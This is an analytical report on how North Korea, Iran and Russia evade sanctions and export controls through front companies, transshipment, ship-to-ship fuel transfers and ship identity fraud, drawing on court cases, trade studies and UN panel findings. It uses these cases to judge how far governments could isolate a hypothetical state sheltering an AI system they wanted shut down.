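# Sanctions Evasion by North Korea, Iran and Russia: How Isolated a State Hosting an Outlaw AI Could Be Made

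## What it means to isolate a state, and how the three are sanctioned

North Korea, Iran and Russia are among the most heavily sanctioned states in the world. Other governments forbid or restrict much of the trade, finance and travel that would normally connect them to foreign economies, but all three still obtain foreign chips, machinery, fuel and money. Investigators, courts and UN bodies have spent years recording how they do it. Their findings help in judging how far other governments could cut off a state that sheltered an AI system they wanted shut down, which no government has yet had to attempt.

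No state has hosted an outlaw AI, so the evidence has to come from states that others tried to isolate for different reasons. North Korea and Iran were sanctioned over nuclear weapons, and Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. The three are useful partly because they differ, and a state hosting an outlaw AI might resemble any of them. North Korea is small and poor, and the bans on it bind nearly everyone on paper. Iran faces one very powerful adversary, as well as UN sanctions that two permanent members of the Security Council deny are in force. Russia is a large economy facing a wide coalition with large gaps. Iraq was under a more complete embargo in the 1990s, but that was before the modern chips that matter most here.

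A state can also lose most of its foreign trade without changing the behavior it was sanctioned for. The evidence from these three states can help to measure the loss of trade, rather than whether sanctions make a state comply.

### Three legal instruments

Sanctions are legal bans or limits on trade, finance or travel that governments impose on a state, firm or person to change its conduct or weaken it. In December 2017, for example, the UN Security Council banned all member states from supplying North Korea with industrial machinery, including items such as lathes that a factory could legally sell to almost anyone else.

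Export controls apply to listed goods and technology, which require a licence to ship whoever the buyer is. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require one for advanced AI accelerators (chips for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100) going to China, even when the US government had no particular complaint against the buyer. Many controlled items, such as ordinary microchips, bearings and machine tools, are dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

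Secondary sanctions penalize firms in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned party. An order President Biden signed in December 2023 let the US Treasury punish foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. A bank in Istanbul or Dubai may break no local law by taking such a payment, but it risks losing its correspondent account in New York, the account at an American bank that it uses for dollar payments. Washington can thus extend a ban to countries that never agreed to it, provided the firms there have something to lose in America.

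### Four outcomes

Arguments about whether sanctions work often fail to distinguish between different results. The strongest is denial, which means the target cannot get a good in the quantity and quality its use requires, at any price it can pay. Short of that, the target may get less of the good than before. Or it may get as much as it wants, but with delays, in poor quality or at a price premium (the percentage a sanctioned buyer pays above what other buyers pay).

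The weakest result is rerouting. A front company, which buys, sells or pays on behalf of a hidden sanctioned party, orders the goods, and they travel through a third country, which is called transshipment. Transshipment is ordinary commerce unless someone uses it to hide the real destination. In other cases, called diversion, the maker sells the goods lawfully, but a dealer along the way redirects them to a buyer who is barred from having them. If about as much arrives as before, at about the same price, the ban has changed little besides the route.

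Whether a state has been denied a good depends on what it needs the good for as much as on the good itself. A few hundred smuggled AI accelerators might be enough for a weapons-design bureau but close to useless for training a very large model, which takes tens of thousands. A seized crate of chips therefore proves only that some chips are being smuggled. Nor does a collapse in direct sales prove that supply has stopped, since the goods may be arriving by another route.

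North Korea's coal exports shrank a great deal after the UN banned them, but smuggling continued on a large scale. North Korea sold China about 22.5 million tonnes in 2016, according to Chinese customs figures. The Security Council banned all North Korean coal exports in August 2017, and that December it authorised states to seize ships caught smuggling coal in their waters, as the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2017) records. A UN expert panel reported in 2020 that North Korea had still exported 3.7 million tonnes in the first eight months of 2019, most of it by ship-to-ship transfer, in which crews move cargo between vessels at sea, which can hide where it came from. Crews in this trade often also switch off the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's identity and position by radio.

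At that pace, a full year's exports would come to some 5.5 million tonnes, about a quarter of the 2016 figure. The comparison is rough because 2016 was a high year and the panel's number rested on one government's estimate, which could not include any undetected shipments. Still, actual exports would have to be several times what the panel thought before one could conclude that the ban had only rerouted the trade.

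### North Korea: universal on paper

The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in ten resolutions between 2006 and 2017. The early ones dealt mainly with weapons and luxury goods, and later ones targeted the wider economy. By September 2017, the bans were meant to block about 90 per cent of the country's already small 2016 exports, according to a note by the law firm Steptoe.

Resolution 2397, the last of the ten, followed that December. It banned North Korea from importing industrial machinery, vehicles and metals, and from exporting food, machinery, electrical equipment, stone, wood and ships. It also lowered the cap on refined fuel imports and gave every state 24 months to send North Korean workers home. A United Nations summary lists narrow exceptions, including spare parts for civilian airliners already in use and Russian coal passing through the North Korean port of Rajin.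 All fifteen members of the Council, including China and Russia, voted for the resolution.

Until 2024 the Security Council had a panel of eight experts to check whether governments carried out such bans. It created the panel in 2009 and renewed it without a dissenting vote for 14 years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the next renewal, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. Russia's envoy called the panel a biased tool of the West and complained that the sanctions had no end date. The American envoy said Russia cast the veto because the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. The American account seems to fit the timing better, since several members at the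 same meeting accused Moscow of buying North Korean munitions for its war in Ukraine.

Because of the veto, the panel's mandate to monitor the sanctions expired on 30 April 2024. The resolutions that impose them are still in force.

Eleven governments filled part of the gap that October by founding the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). The British foreign ministry's *Joint statement on establishing Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* (2024) lists them as South Korea, Japan, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. All of them already wanted the sanctions enforced, which is both a strength and a weakness. Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, says in its *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) that some Council members appear to feel the team lacks the authority of a body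 mandated by the Council.

The MSMT reported in 2025 on North Korea's military dealings with Russia and on its cyber operations. In September 2026 it reported on labour, counting around 100,000 North Korean workers in at least 17 countries, most of them in China and Russia, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'*. The deadline for sending them home had passed almost seven years earlier.

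### Iran: American sanctions, disputed UN sanctions and a war

Most of the pressure on Iran has come from the United States, which has barred nearly all American trade with the country since 1995. In 2018 it left the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and resumed threatening foreign buyers of Iranian oil with secondary sanctions. Its 2026 campaign against Iran's finances has extended to exchange houses, which change money and also settle Iran's foreign trade through companies abroad.

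Governments disagree about whether UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025. Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran, included a mechanism known as snapback, which let any party to the deal notify the Council that another party was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, describes this as a reverse veto, because a permanent member could use its veto to bring the sanctions back but not to prevent their return.

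France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025 to bring back UN sanctions on Iran. On 26 September the Security Council rejected a Russian and Chinese draft for a six-month delay by nine votes to four, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* dates the return of sanctions to 27 September. Other accounts, including Sedehi's, give the 28th; the deadline fell in the evening in New York, when it was already the next day in Europe. Under the American interpretation, every UN member must now apply an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and a freeze on listed assets.

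Russia, China and Iran answer that UN sanctions were not restored and that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. According to Sedehi, they argue that the Europeans acted in bad faith, skipped the nuclear deal's dispute procedure and had broken the deal themselves by going along with American sanctions. The procedural argument is awkward for the Europeans, who had once used it against Iran. Their own alleged breaches are a weaker legal argument, because the International Court of Justice has generally been unwilling to decide cases on that ground.

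The merits of the dispute may matter less for isolation in practice than the rules of the committee that oversees the sanctions. It decides by consensus, so two members who think it no longer exists can stop it from listing any new firm. In April 2026 China and Russia apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list, and they rejected the candidates for Iran's expert panel, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). On 17 September they vetoed the panel's mandate. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) quotes Britain's ambassador comparing this with the earlier veto over North Korea and insisting that the sanctions still bind every member state.

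The legal dispute was already under way when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran then in effect closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. The Times of Israel's *‘Break the blockade’* reports that the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports after talks in April failed, and paused the blockade for about a month under an interim deal. That deal, signed on 17 June, called for a waiver of American oil sanctions, which Washington granted and then revoked on 7 July, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026).

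By early December Iran's crude exports had fallen to nearly zero, according to International Business Times' *Trump's 'Ironclad' Blockade Has Cost Iran Over $33 Billion, U.S. Says* (2026), and the US military had redirected at least 163 vessels, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Warships caused this fall in exports, so it is poor evidence of what legal bans achieve alone. The blockade had not made Iran surrender. In the opinion piece *Trump’s ‘no war, no peace’ strategy on Iran has run its course*, Al-Sharif cites an International Monetary Fund projection that Iran's economy will shrink by 7.6 per cent in 2026, but finds Tehran's terms unchanged.

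### Russia: a coalition with large gaps

No UN sanctions apply to Russia over Ukraine, because Russia can veto them. Instead, a coalition including the United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and South Korea has sanctioned it since the invasion of February 2022, with each member acting under its own laws. The coalition froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut large Russian banks off from SWIFT, the network that carries payment instructions between banks. It also stopped sales of advanced chips, machine tools and aircraft parts, and the American rules cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. From December 2022 the EU banned imports of most seaborne Russian crude, while the Group of Seven barred Western shippers and insurers from helping move Russian oil elsewhere if it sold above a set price.

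The sanctioning countries later agreed on a list of "common high-priority" goods to watch most closely, all of them found in or needed for Russian weapons. Most are ordinary electronic parts that many countries make or resell.

China, India, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates did not join the coalition sanctioning Russia, so traders there can generally sell Russia goods that the coalition bans without breaking the law at home. The coalition can reach those traders through secondary sanctions or through controls on coalition goods that pass through these countries. Some banks in the four countries have refused Russian payments for fear of American penalties. Some of these payments have moved to stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar or the ruble.

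### Why the three reject the measures

Pyongyang, Tehran and Moscow all call many of these measures illegitimate, on different grounds. North Korea cites the UN Charter's principles of sovereignty and non-interference, and says that its dealings with other countries rest on treaties no third party may investigate. It rejects even the resolutions that the Council passed unanimously. When eleven countries and the EU restated their support for enforcement in October 2026, North Korea's foreign ministry replied that the West was the isolated party, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). Iran objects more narrowly to snapback, which its foreign minister called "legally void".

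Russia argues that only the Security Council may lawfully impose sanctions, and that states that impose them on their own breach the Charter. Bolivia's delegate also called unilateral sanctions a violation of international law, even while voting for resolution 2397. The argument suits Russia, because it would put every permanent member of the Council, and any state that a permanent member chose to protect, beyond the reach of sanctions.

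No court is likely to settle these disputes soon. In practice, third countries can cite them as a reason to do nothing, and Sedehi thinks many states may respond to the UN sanctions on Iran this way.

| Target | Who enforces | Who abstains | What the measures ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | On paper, all UN members; eleven governments monitor through the MSMT | China and Russia are bound by the bans but host most of the workers abroad | Arms, coal, textiles and most other exports; imports of machinery, vehicles and metals; fuel above a cap; work abroad |
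| Iran | The United States, since April 2026 also by naval blockade; Britain, France, Germany and others that accept snapback | China and Russia, which deny that UN sanctions returned | Under US law, oil sales, banking and nearly all American trade; under the disputed UN measures, arms, missile technology and the use of listed assets |
| Russia | The United States, the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia, South Korea and others | China, India, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates | Advanced chips, machine tools and aircraft parts; large banks' use of SWIFT; most seaborne crude into the EU |

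## Front companies and transshipment of dual-use goods

Feldstein and Brauer report in *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls* (2024) that Russia gets about 98 per cent of its foreign military components through third countries. Most of these components are ordinary dual-use parts. Each firm in the supply chain may know only its own supplier and buyer, which makes the trade hard to trace and even harder to stop.

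### One supply chain from New York to Russia

In 2023 American prosecutors charged three people with sending chips and other electronics to Russia through two small companies in Brooklyn, and all three pleaded guilty the next year. Nikolay Goltsev, who lived in Montreal, took orders from Russian firms. He and a partner in Brooklyn, Salimdzhon Nasriddinov, bought the parts from American manufacturers and shipped them abroad about 300 times.

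The manufacturers saw an order from a company in New York. A sale inside the United States needs no export licence, so the seller only had to judge whether the buyer was honest about what the parts were for. Goltsev wrote to manufacturers under false names, including "Nick Stevens".

The Brooklyn companies then sent the parts to firms in Turkey, Hong Kong, India, China and the United Arab Emirates. Goltsev and Nasriddinov knew that the parts would go on to Russia, but an American customs officer would see only a parcel of common electronics for a foreign trading firm. Most microchips need an export licence only for a few destinations, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea, as Kossek and Stewart explain in *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* (2024).

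Enforcement usually fails when the trading firm resells to a Russian importer. American export controls still apply to an American chip in Hong Kong or Dubai, but no American official watches the sale, and local law generally allows it. The importer also has little to hide from its own government, because in March 2022 Russia legalised "parallel imports", which are genuine goods imported without the trademark owner's consent. *A Game of Cat and Mouse* (Wiśniewska and Rudnik, 2025) reports that Russian officials valued these imports at about $70 billion over the first two years. That figure includes some goods that were not under sanctions.

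Prosecutors said some parts from Brooklyn turned up in Russian weapons in Ukraine, including Orlan-10 drones. They could connect the factory's order to the Russian buyer because they had the defendants' messages. Without the messages, each set of records would have shown a plausible sale between two firms, neither a Russian arms maker.

Chips often change hands more times than this. Kossek and Stewart describe several distributors reselling the same chips before anyone exports them to Russia. The last seller is usually a short-lived trading company in Hong Kong or mainland China. When the US Treasury sanctions one, another soon appears, and the Russian importers are just as short-lived. The trader's office can also be far from the goods. From March 2023, some Russian customs data showed chips arriving from Malaysia, Taiwan, Vietnam, Thailand and the United States instead of Hong Kong, but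 companies based in Hong Kong still sold almost all of them.

Russian officials also look for transshipment routes themselves. According to Feldstein and Brauer, leaked emails obtained by The New York Times show that Russia's trade office in Morocco approached the head of the port of Tanger Med soon after the invasion. By November 2022 crews there were unloading electronics from China and Taiwan and putting them on ships to Russia. The route could have carried about $10 million of goods a year, according to the emails. By Kossek and Stewart's count, Russia was importing about $200 million of the most closely watched chips every month by mid-2023, so closing the Tanger Med route would have made little difference.

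### Two cases from Iran and North Korea

In December 2024 prosecutors in Massachusetts charged Mohammad Abedini, the head of an Iranian navigation company, and Mahdi Sadeghi, an engineer at an American chipmaker. They alleged that Abedini set up a front company in Switzerland to obtain American electronics and that Sadeghi helped him from inside the chipmaker. They also said Abedini's Iranian firm had made the navigation unit in the drone that killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024. Italy arrested Abedini at Washington's request but released him within weeks, before an American court could try him. If the allegations are true, the Swiss company hid Abedini's role from the chipmaker's compliance staff, although one of the chipmaker's engineers knew about it.

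In 2009 the US Treasury barred Americans from dealing with Alex Tsai, a Taiwanese trader it accused of supplying North Korea's main arms dealer. Tsai kept trading under new company names. His son, who lived near Chicago, bought a precision grinding machine there and shipped it to Taiwan. Tsai pleaded guilty in Chicago and received a two-year sentence in 2015. His offence was evading the ban on dealing with him, so the court did not have to establish whether the machine reached North Korea.

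Each case began when the United States took an interest in a particular man. Officials with only the trade records would have seen electronics going to Switzerland and a grinder going to Taiwan.

### The countries in the middle

China, including Hong Kong, is by far the largest channel to Russia. The *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026), from the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, put China's share of reported exports of common high-priority goods to Russia at about 75 per cent and found that direct exports from the sanctioning countries had practically disappeared. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology*, found that Hong Kong supplies a rising share of Russia's imported processors and integrated circuits, which they think may show how coalition-made chips still get through.

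According to Feldstein and Brauer, the United Arab Emirates exported fifteen times as many chips to Russia in 2022 as in 2021. They also describe a colony of traders in Dubai buying electronics for Russia. Turkey's total exports to Russia reached a record in 2022. Goods have come even from Taiwan, a member of the coalition, where a Russian firm bought more than $20 million of computer-controlled machine tools from traders. The tools were sent in 63 shipments, some directly to Moscow and others through China and Turkey. *Private Sector Compliance* (2026), a set of training slides from the Stockholm School of Economics, tells companies to watch their branches in all five places especially closely.

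Most of these traders want money and are not trying to help Russia win. Wiśniewska and Rudnik argue that China, Iran and North Korea may have ideological reasons for helping Russia, but that countries such as Turkey trade for profit and earn far more from the West. They judge that Western pressure on these countries has therefore largely worked, and that the threat of secondary sanctions alone has often been enough. This would matter a good deal to a state hosting an outlaw AI, because middlemen who trade only for profit will leave if the risk outweighs it, while those whose governments want the host to survive may stay.

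### What the bans did to Russian imports

*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. It combines Russian customs records of individual shipments with a list, partly compiled by hand, of what 35 countries had banned and when. It counts the same product from different countries separately, because Germany, for example, may have banned the sale of a bearing when Turkey had not. The bans covered 36 per cent of Russia's pre-war imports by value.

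They then used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group hit by some event with the change in a group that escaped it. In simplified form, their main equation is:

log of imports = θ × (banned variety, after the invasion) + product-by-country effect + product-by-quarter effect + country-by-quarter effect

The last two terms remove the obvious rival explanations. The product-by-quarter effect absorbs any wartime rise in Russia's demand for bearings from all countries, and the country-by-quarter effect absorbs any decline from German firms leaving Russia whether or not their goods were banned. θ measures the remaining change, which goes with the ban itself. The estimate is −0.802, and since e^−0.802 is about 0.45, imports of banned varieties fell by 55 per cent relative to the others. The fall deepened to 72 per cent by the end of 2023. The two groups had moved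 together before the invasion, which makes it more believable that the bans caused the gap.

Russia's imports of sanctioned products from ten friendly countries, including China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, more than doubled, offsetting about half of the loss. Imports of sanctioned products from all countries combined fell by 27 per cent relative to other products, or by about 18 per cent in a version of the test that used the date of each ban.

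The regressions seem to count every product line equally, so a chemical that Russia buys in small amounts counts as much as a processor it buys by the million. The percentages therefore do not translate directly into dollars. The raw totals show a milder effect. Monthly imports of sanctioned products fell from a prewar peak of $24 billion to $14 billion in March 2022, then recovered to around $18 billion in 2023, still below the 2021 average.

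Losing these imports hurt Russian firms. Only 2.5 per cent of them had imported a variety that a government later banned, but those firms' revenue fell by about 14 per cent compared with similar firms, and by nearly 18 per cent in science and technology. The value of the government contracts they won fell by 31 per cent, so the state did not make up for the lost revenue with orders. Their suppliers and customers also lost sales. Egorov and colleagues found that highly exposed industries shrank as a whole, so the losses were not just business moving to competitors.

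### Rerouted Western goods or new suppliers

It matters for enforcement whether the replacement goods were rerouted Western products or new products from elsewhere. Western governments can pressure the resellers of a German machine, but they have much less control over a Chinese factory that makes its own machines.

Egorov and colleagues used Russian customs forms, which record both where a shipment came from and where the goods were made. Almost all the increase in imports from friendly countries consisted of goods made elsewhere, and about two-thirds of it came originally from the sanctioning countries. The true share could be higher, because importers had good reason to hide a Western origin.

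In *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, a paper for Japan's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), Ito (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He agrees that direct trade fell, with EU exports to Russia down 73 per cent for listed goods and 93 per cent for high-priority goods. But he found little sign that other countries were passing EU goods on. For most goods and countries, 1 per cent more imports of a product from the EU went with only about 0.02 or 0.03 per cent more exports of that product to Russia. He concludes that Russia mostly found other suppliers.

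Ito's test would miss much of what Egorov and colleagues observe. It covers Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, China, India and Turkey, but not Hong Kong or the Emirates, and it follows only goods that came from the EU. It would not count an American chip that a Hong Kong firm bought in Taiwan. Kossek and Stewart found that Chinese brands made up less than a tenth of Russia's chip imports in the most sensitive categories. Egorov and colleagues' account is probably the more accurate one up to the end of 2023, when their data stop. China may well have replaced more Western products since then.

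The route through Central Asia was smaller than early news reports suggested. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan share a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross between them with few checks. *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) compared EU and British exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods to these countries and to the rest of the world, before and after March 2022. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by an extra 30 per cent. The increase equalled only about a tenth of the direct trade Russia had lost, although the replacement rate was high for more than 200 product lines. Some of the goods may never have reached Central Asia, because lorries bound for Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan can cross Russia on the way and leave their cargo there.

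KSE studied high-priority goods again in 2026, and Risinger and Hilgenstock report little evidence of large-scale diversion through the customs union. The diversion that does occur often goes through Kazakhstan. Eurasianet's *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions-busting* (2026) cites a Washington group's finding that shipments of some of these goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia grew in 2025. The two findings are compatible, since shipments of a few items can grow quickly and still be a small part of the total. But nobody can check this closely, because Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan withhold detailed figures on trade in specific goods.

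### Was Russia resilient?

Feldstein and Brauer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, call Russia "exceptionally resilient". They say its imports of transistors and microprocessors dropped steeply in 2022 but then returned to prewar levels. They attribute the recovery to lasting features of the world economy: ordinary chips are widely available, supply chains are long, and many governments see no reason to choose sides. In their view, better enforcement would hinder Russia but would not cut it off.

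Egorov and colleagues argue that the bans were not largely symbolic. A 55 per cent fall in banned varieties is a large effect for any trade policy, especially one aimed at one of the world's biggest economies, which borders China. The damage to firms persisted through 2023.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different goods. Egorov and colleagues found no significant fall in the sanctioned components that Ukrainian military intelligence considers critical for Russian weapons, compared with other goods. Russia's semiconductor imports roughly doubled from their 2021 value. The losses were mainly in goods that the Russian state wanted less. A government under sanctions can decide which shortages to accept, and Moscow apparently let civilian industry go short while keeping missile factories supplied.

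Russia needed many more chips once it was at war, so the doubling of its chip imports may still have left it short. Part of the increase also came from higher prices. The Moscow Times (2025) reported a study which found that Chinese export-controlled goods cost Russia 87 per cent more in 2024 than in 2021. The total weight of the most sensitive chips that Russia imported fell slightly while their value rose.

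Russia's chip imports may not have risen after the invasion of Ukraine. Kossek and Stewart compared two sources for the four most sensitive chip categories. Exporting countries reported to the UN that their sales to Russia in 2022 and 2023 were between a third and a half of the level before the invasion. But Russian customs data show imports of $200 million to $300 million a month in 2023, up from $50 million to $150 million in 2020 and 2021.

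According to the KSE Institute's *CHP Q2 2026 Report* (2026), Russia's total imports of high-priority goods have fallen by more than half in value. The report has no data from the Emirates and only partial data from Hong Kong, Kazakhstan and several other countries. It still covers 97 to 98 per cent of Russia's imports overall, but chips are small and valuable, and much of the trade in them runs through places where the data are missing or incomplete. For chips, Russian customs records seem the better guide, because a Russian importer has less reason to conceal a purchase from Russian customs than a Hong Kong trader has to conceal a sale to Russia.

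### Why cheap chips are the hardest case

An ordinary microchip may cost a few dollars and fit in an envelope. Manufacturers sell huge numbers through distributors, and most manufacturers never learn who the final user is. Feldstein and Brauer note that the Orlan-10 drone's generator uses a Texas Instruments chip common in heating and air-conditioning systems, and that other parts of the drone use chips found in washing machines and weather stations. A government cannot require a licence for every such sale without slowing much of world manufacturing.

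Even at $300 million a month, Russia's imports of the most sensitive chips would come to $3.6 billion a year, well under 1 per cent of world chip sales. Inspectors would have to find those chips among all the others, and a dealer who lost one consignment could order the same parts from another distributor.

Arms makers can also adapt their designs to whatever parts they can get. Russia has trouble buying military-grade chips, which withstand high temperatures, so its engineers use consumer chips with heat sinks and thick insulation. Blocking sales of one chip therefore achieves little if a dozen others would work, so governments keep adding more commonplace goods to their control lists. In 2026 the European Union moved to add laboratory glassware and certain high-performance lubricants to the goods it bans from export to Russia.

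An AI data centre also needs many ordinary chips, in its power supplies, cooling equipment and network switches. If other governments could not keep such parts out of Russian missiles, they would be unlikely to keep them out of a data centre in a state hosting an outlaw AI. They would have a better chance of blocking parts that only a few companies make and that are hard to replace, such as AI accelerators, although smugglers have moved those too.

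## Refined fuel for North Korea

Fuel is much harder to smuggle unseen than microchips. Even a poor country needs many tanker loads a year, and satellites can photograph the tankers. The Security Council also set a numerical limit on North Korea's fuel imports, so outsiders can try to work out whether the country has exceeded it, and by how much.

### The cap

UN Security Council Resolution 2397 lets countries send North Korea a combined total of up to 500,000 barrels of refined petroleum products, such as petrol and diesel, in each calendar year from 2018. Every thirty days, a supplying government must tell the Council's sanctions committee how much it has sent and who took part in the sale. Nobody connected with North Korea's weapons programmes may be involved, and the fuel must be used only for the population's livelihood needs.

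North Korea imported 4.5 million barrels of refined products in 2016, according to a fact sheet reproduced in London Korean Links' *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017), so the cap amounted to a cut of 89 per cent. The UN Security Council set a looser limit on crude oil, which North Korea can refine at home, of four million barrels a year. That was roughly what the country already imported, judging by an American estimate of 8.5 million barrels for crude and products together, reported in BloombergQuint's *Sanctions to Cut North Korea Fuel Imports as Crude Keeps Flowing* (2017).

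For a population of some 26 million, 500,000 barrels a year is about three litres per person. Including crude, the total is still under 30 litres, compared with a world average of around 700. North Korea can manage with so little oil because most of its energy comes from coal and hydropower.

### One cargo in October 2018

On 28 October 2018 the tanker Ocean Explorer transferred 57,623 barrels of fuel, worth $5.7 million, to another tanker, the Yuk Tung, at sea. The cargo was more than a tenth of the yearly cap. The UN Panel of Experts (2019) considered the transfer the most sophisticated case of ship identity fraud linked to North Korea that it had found.

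The sale began in Singapore, where Hin Leong, the region's leading oil trader, agreed to supply a customer it knew, Yuantai Fuel Trading. People claiming to represent Golden Luxury, a company registered in Belize and apparently based in Taiwan, had approached Yuantai for the fuel. Golden Luxury later produced papers naming a building-materials firm in the United Arab Emirates as its client. Nobody gave the panel credible proof of where the fuel ended up.

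In March 2018 the sanctions committee barred the Yuk Tung from every port and told governments to remove its flag, after it passed fuel to a North Korean tanker that January. From at least 22 May, the Yuk Tung's AIS transmitter gave a false name, Maika, and the identification number of another tanker, the Hika, then anchored more than 7,000 miles away off Togo.

The Yuk Tung and the Hika were built in the same year to the same design, so even a photograph might not have exposed the swap. Someone had also repainted the Yuk Tung's name and number, and it had a false registration certificate from Equatorial Guinea. The Hika reached a scrapyard in Bangladesh on 9 October, so by the time of the transfer the Yuk Tung was using the identity of a ship that no longer sailed.

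No bank, insurer or tracking service raised an alarm. American and Singaporean banks handled the payments, and a leading British insurer covered one of the two ships. Under the type of contract used in this trade, responsibility passes to the buyer as the fuel crosses the ship's rail, so a seller has little commercial reason to ask where the buyer takes it. The panel accepted that Hin Leong had not known about the Yuk Tung, but the company had not adopted the proof-of-delivery clause the panel had suggested to it in May.

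Most supply ships in this trade are older tankers working from ports within 600 nautical miles of the known meeting places in the East China Sea. Brokers often arrange the meetings on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. Some of the explanations given for these meetings were weak. For example, after satellite images showed the Shang Yuan Bao beside a North Korean tanker in May 2018, its Taiwanese manager told the panel that the ship had been supplying drinking water through its fuel hoses.

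North Korean tankers usually bring the fuel to Nampo, on the west coast. They moor at buoys offshore, and underwater pipelines carry the fuel to storage tanks, where workers load it onto trains and lorries. Deliveries are easiest to count by satellite at the buoys.

### Estimating imports from tanker visits

In July 2018 the United States told the sanctions committee that the country's tankers had called at North Korean ports at least 89 times between January and the end of May, probably to unload smuggled fuel. American analysts knew how much each ship could carry but not how full it was, so they calculated three cases. A visit by the An San 1, listed at about 3,000 tonnes, counted as 1,000 tonnes if the ship was a third full, 1,500 if half full and 2,700 if 90 per cent full.

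The three estimates for the 89 visits were about 507,000, 760,000 and 1.37 million barrels. Even by the lowest, North Korea had used up the year's allowance in five months. By 18 August the Americans had counted 148 deliveries.

Russia replied that the cap had not officially been reached, based on the deliveries governments had reported, so there were no grounds to stop legal supplies. In September it called the American evidence "fragmentary", said that computer modelling was not enough, and asked for a full investigation by the panel. Washington blamed objections from Russia and China for the committee's failure to act. The panel said at the time that it lacked definitive proof of a breach, although it had seen transfers become more frequent.

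Part of the Russian complaint was fair, because a port call does not prove a delivery and the highest American figure was nearly three times the lowest. The argument from reported deliveries was much weaker. Smugglers do not report their cargoes, so if the committee counted only what governments declared, no amount of smuggling could bring the total to the cap.

A rough calculation from the American figures suggests that the cap still reduced supply. If the pace up to mid-August had continued all year, with ships of the same average size, North Korea would have received between 1.3 and 3.6 million barrels this way. Reported deliveries would have added at most another half a million. The total was probably below the 2016 figure of 4.5 million, though it would have come close if the tankers had been full.

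The evidence for later years is of the same type. For 2020, the UN Panel of Experts (2021) cited one government's calculation that illicit imports had reached several times the cap by the end of September. The panel's previous annual report had noted that larger foreign tankers had begun sailing directly to North Korean ports. For 2022, Global Trade Review's *North Korea scaling up vessel acquisition to dodge fuel import cap* reports that nearly 800,000 barrels were delivered to Nampo in eight months, based on data that 52 governments submitted on 45 tanker deliveries.

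Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, applied a similar method to 2021 and found a breach even if the tankers were only three-quarters full. RUSI's *North Korea’s Oil Terminals Come Back to Life* adds that tankers arriving at Nampo often appeared heavily loaded, so the lowest of the American cases seems unlikely.

Payments for the fuel provide a separate check on how much North Korea received. Global Trade Review's *North Korea oil imports slump but illicit shipments widespread, UN says* describes bank records showing that four Hong Kong companies paid $45 million to Sino Global, a Taiwanese firm, for oil that reached North Korea between September 2019 and August 2020. At about $99 a barrel, the price of the Yuk Tung's cargo, $45 million would buy about 450,000 barrels. The real quantity may have been larger because oil was cheaper in 2020, and Sino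 Global was only one supplier. When the panel asked who owned the four companies, China answered that it had found no North Korean involvement.

### Russia as the supplier

In March 2024 North Korea's own tankers started loading oil in Russia. RUSI gave the Financial Times satellite images of at least five of them at one oil berth in Vostochny, in the Russian Far East, from 7 March. The images showed two of them later unloading at Chongjin, on North Korea's east coast, according to Ta Nea's *Ο Πούτιν παρέχει ανενόχλητος πετρέλαιο στη Βόρεια Κορέα* (2024). These were the first documented direct deliveries by sea from Russia since 2017. Russia vetoed the UN panel's renewal the same month.

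The first MSMT report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), takes its main figure from an analysis by the Open Source Centre, a British research group, and the BBC. They counted 43 tanker arrivals at the Russian terminal between March and October 2024 and estimated that the ships took away more than a million barrels. NK News' *North Korean tankers transport over one million barrels of oil from Russia* puts the number of ships at 16. For all of 2024, governments reported to the sanctions committee deliveries of only about 60 per cent of the cap, or some 300,000 barrels.

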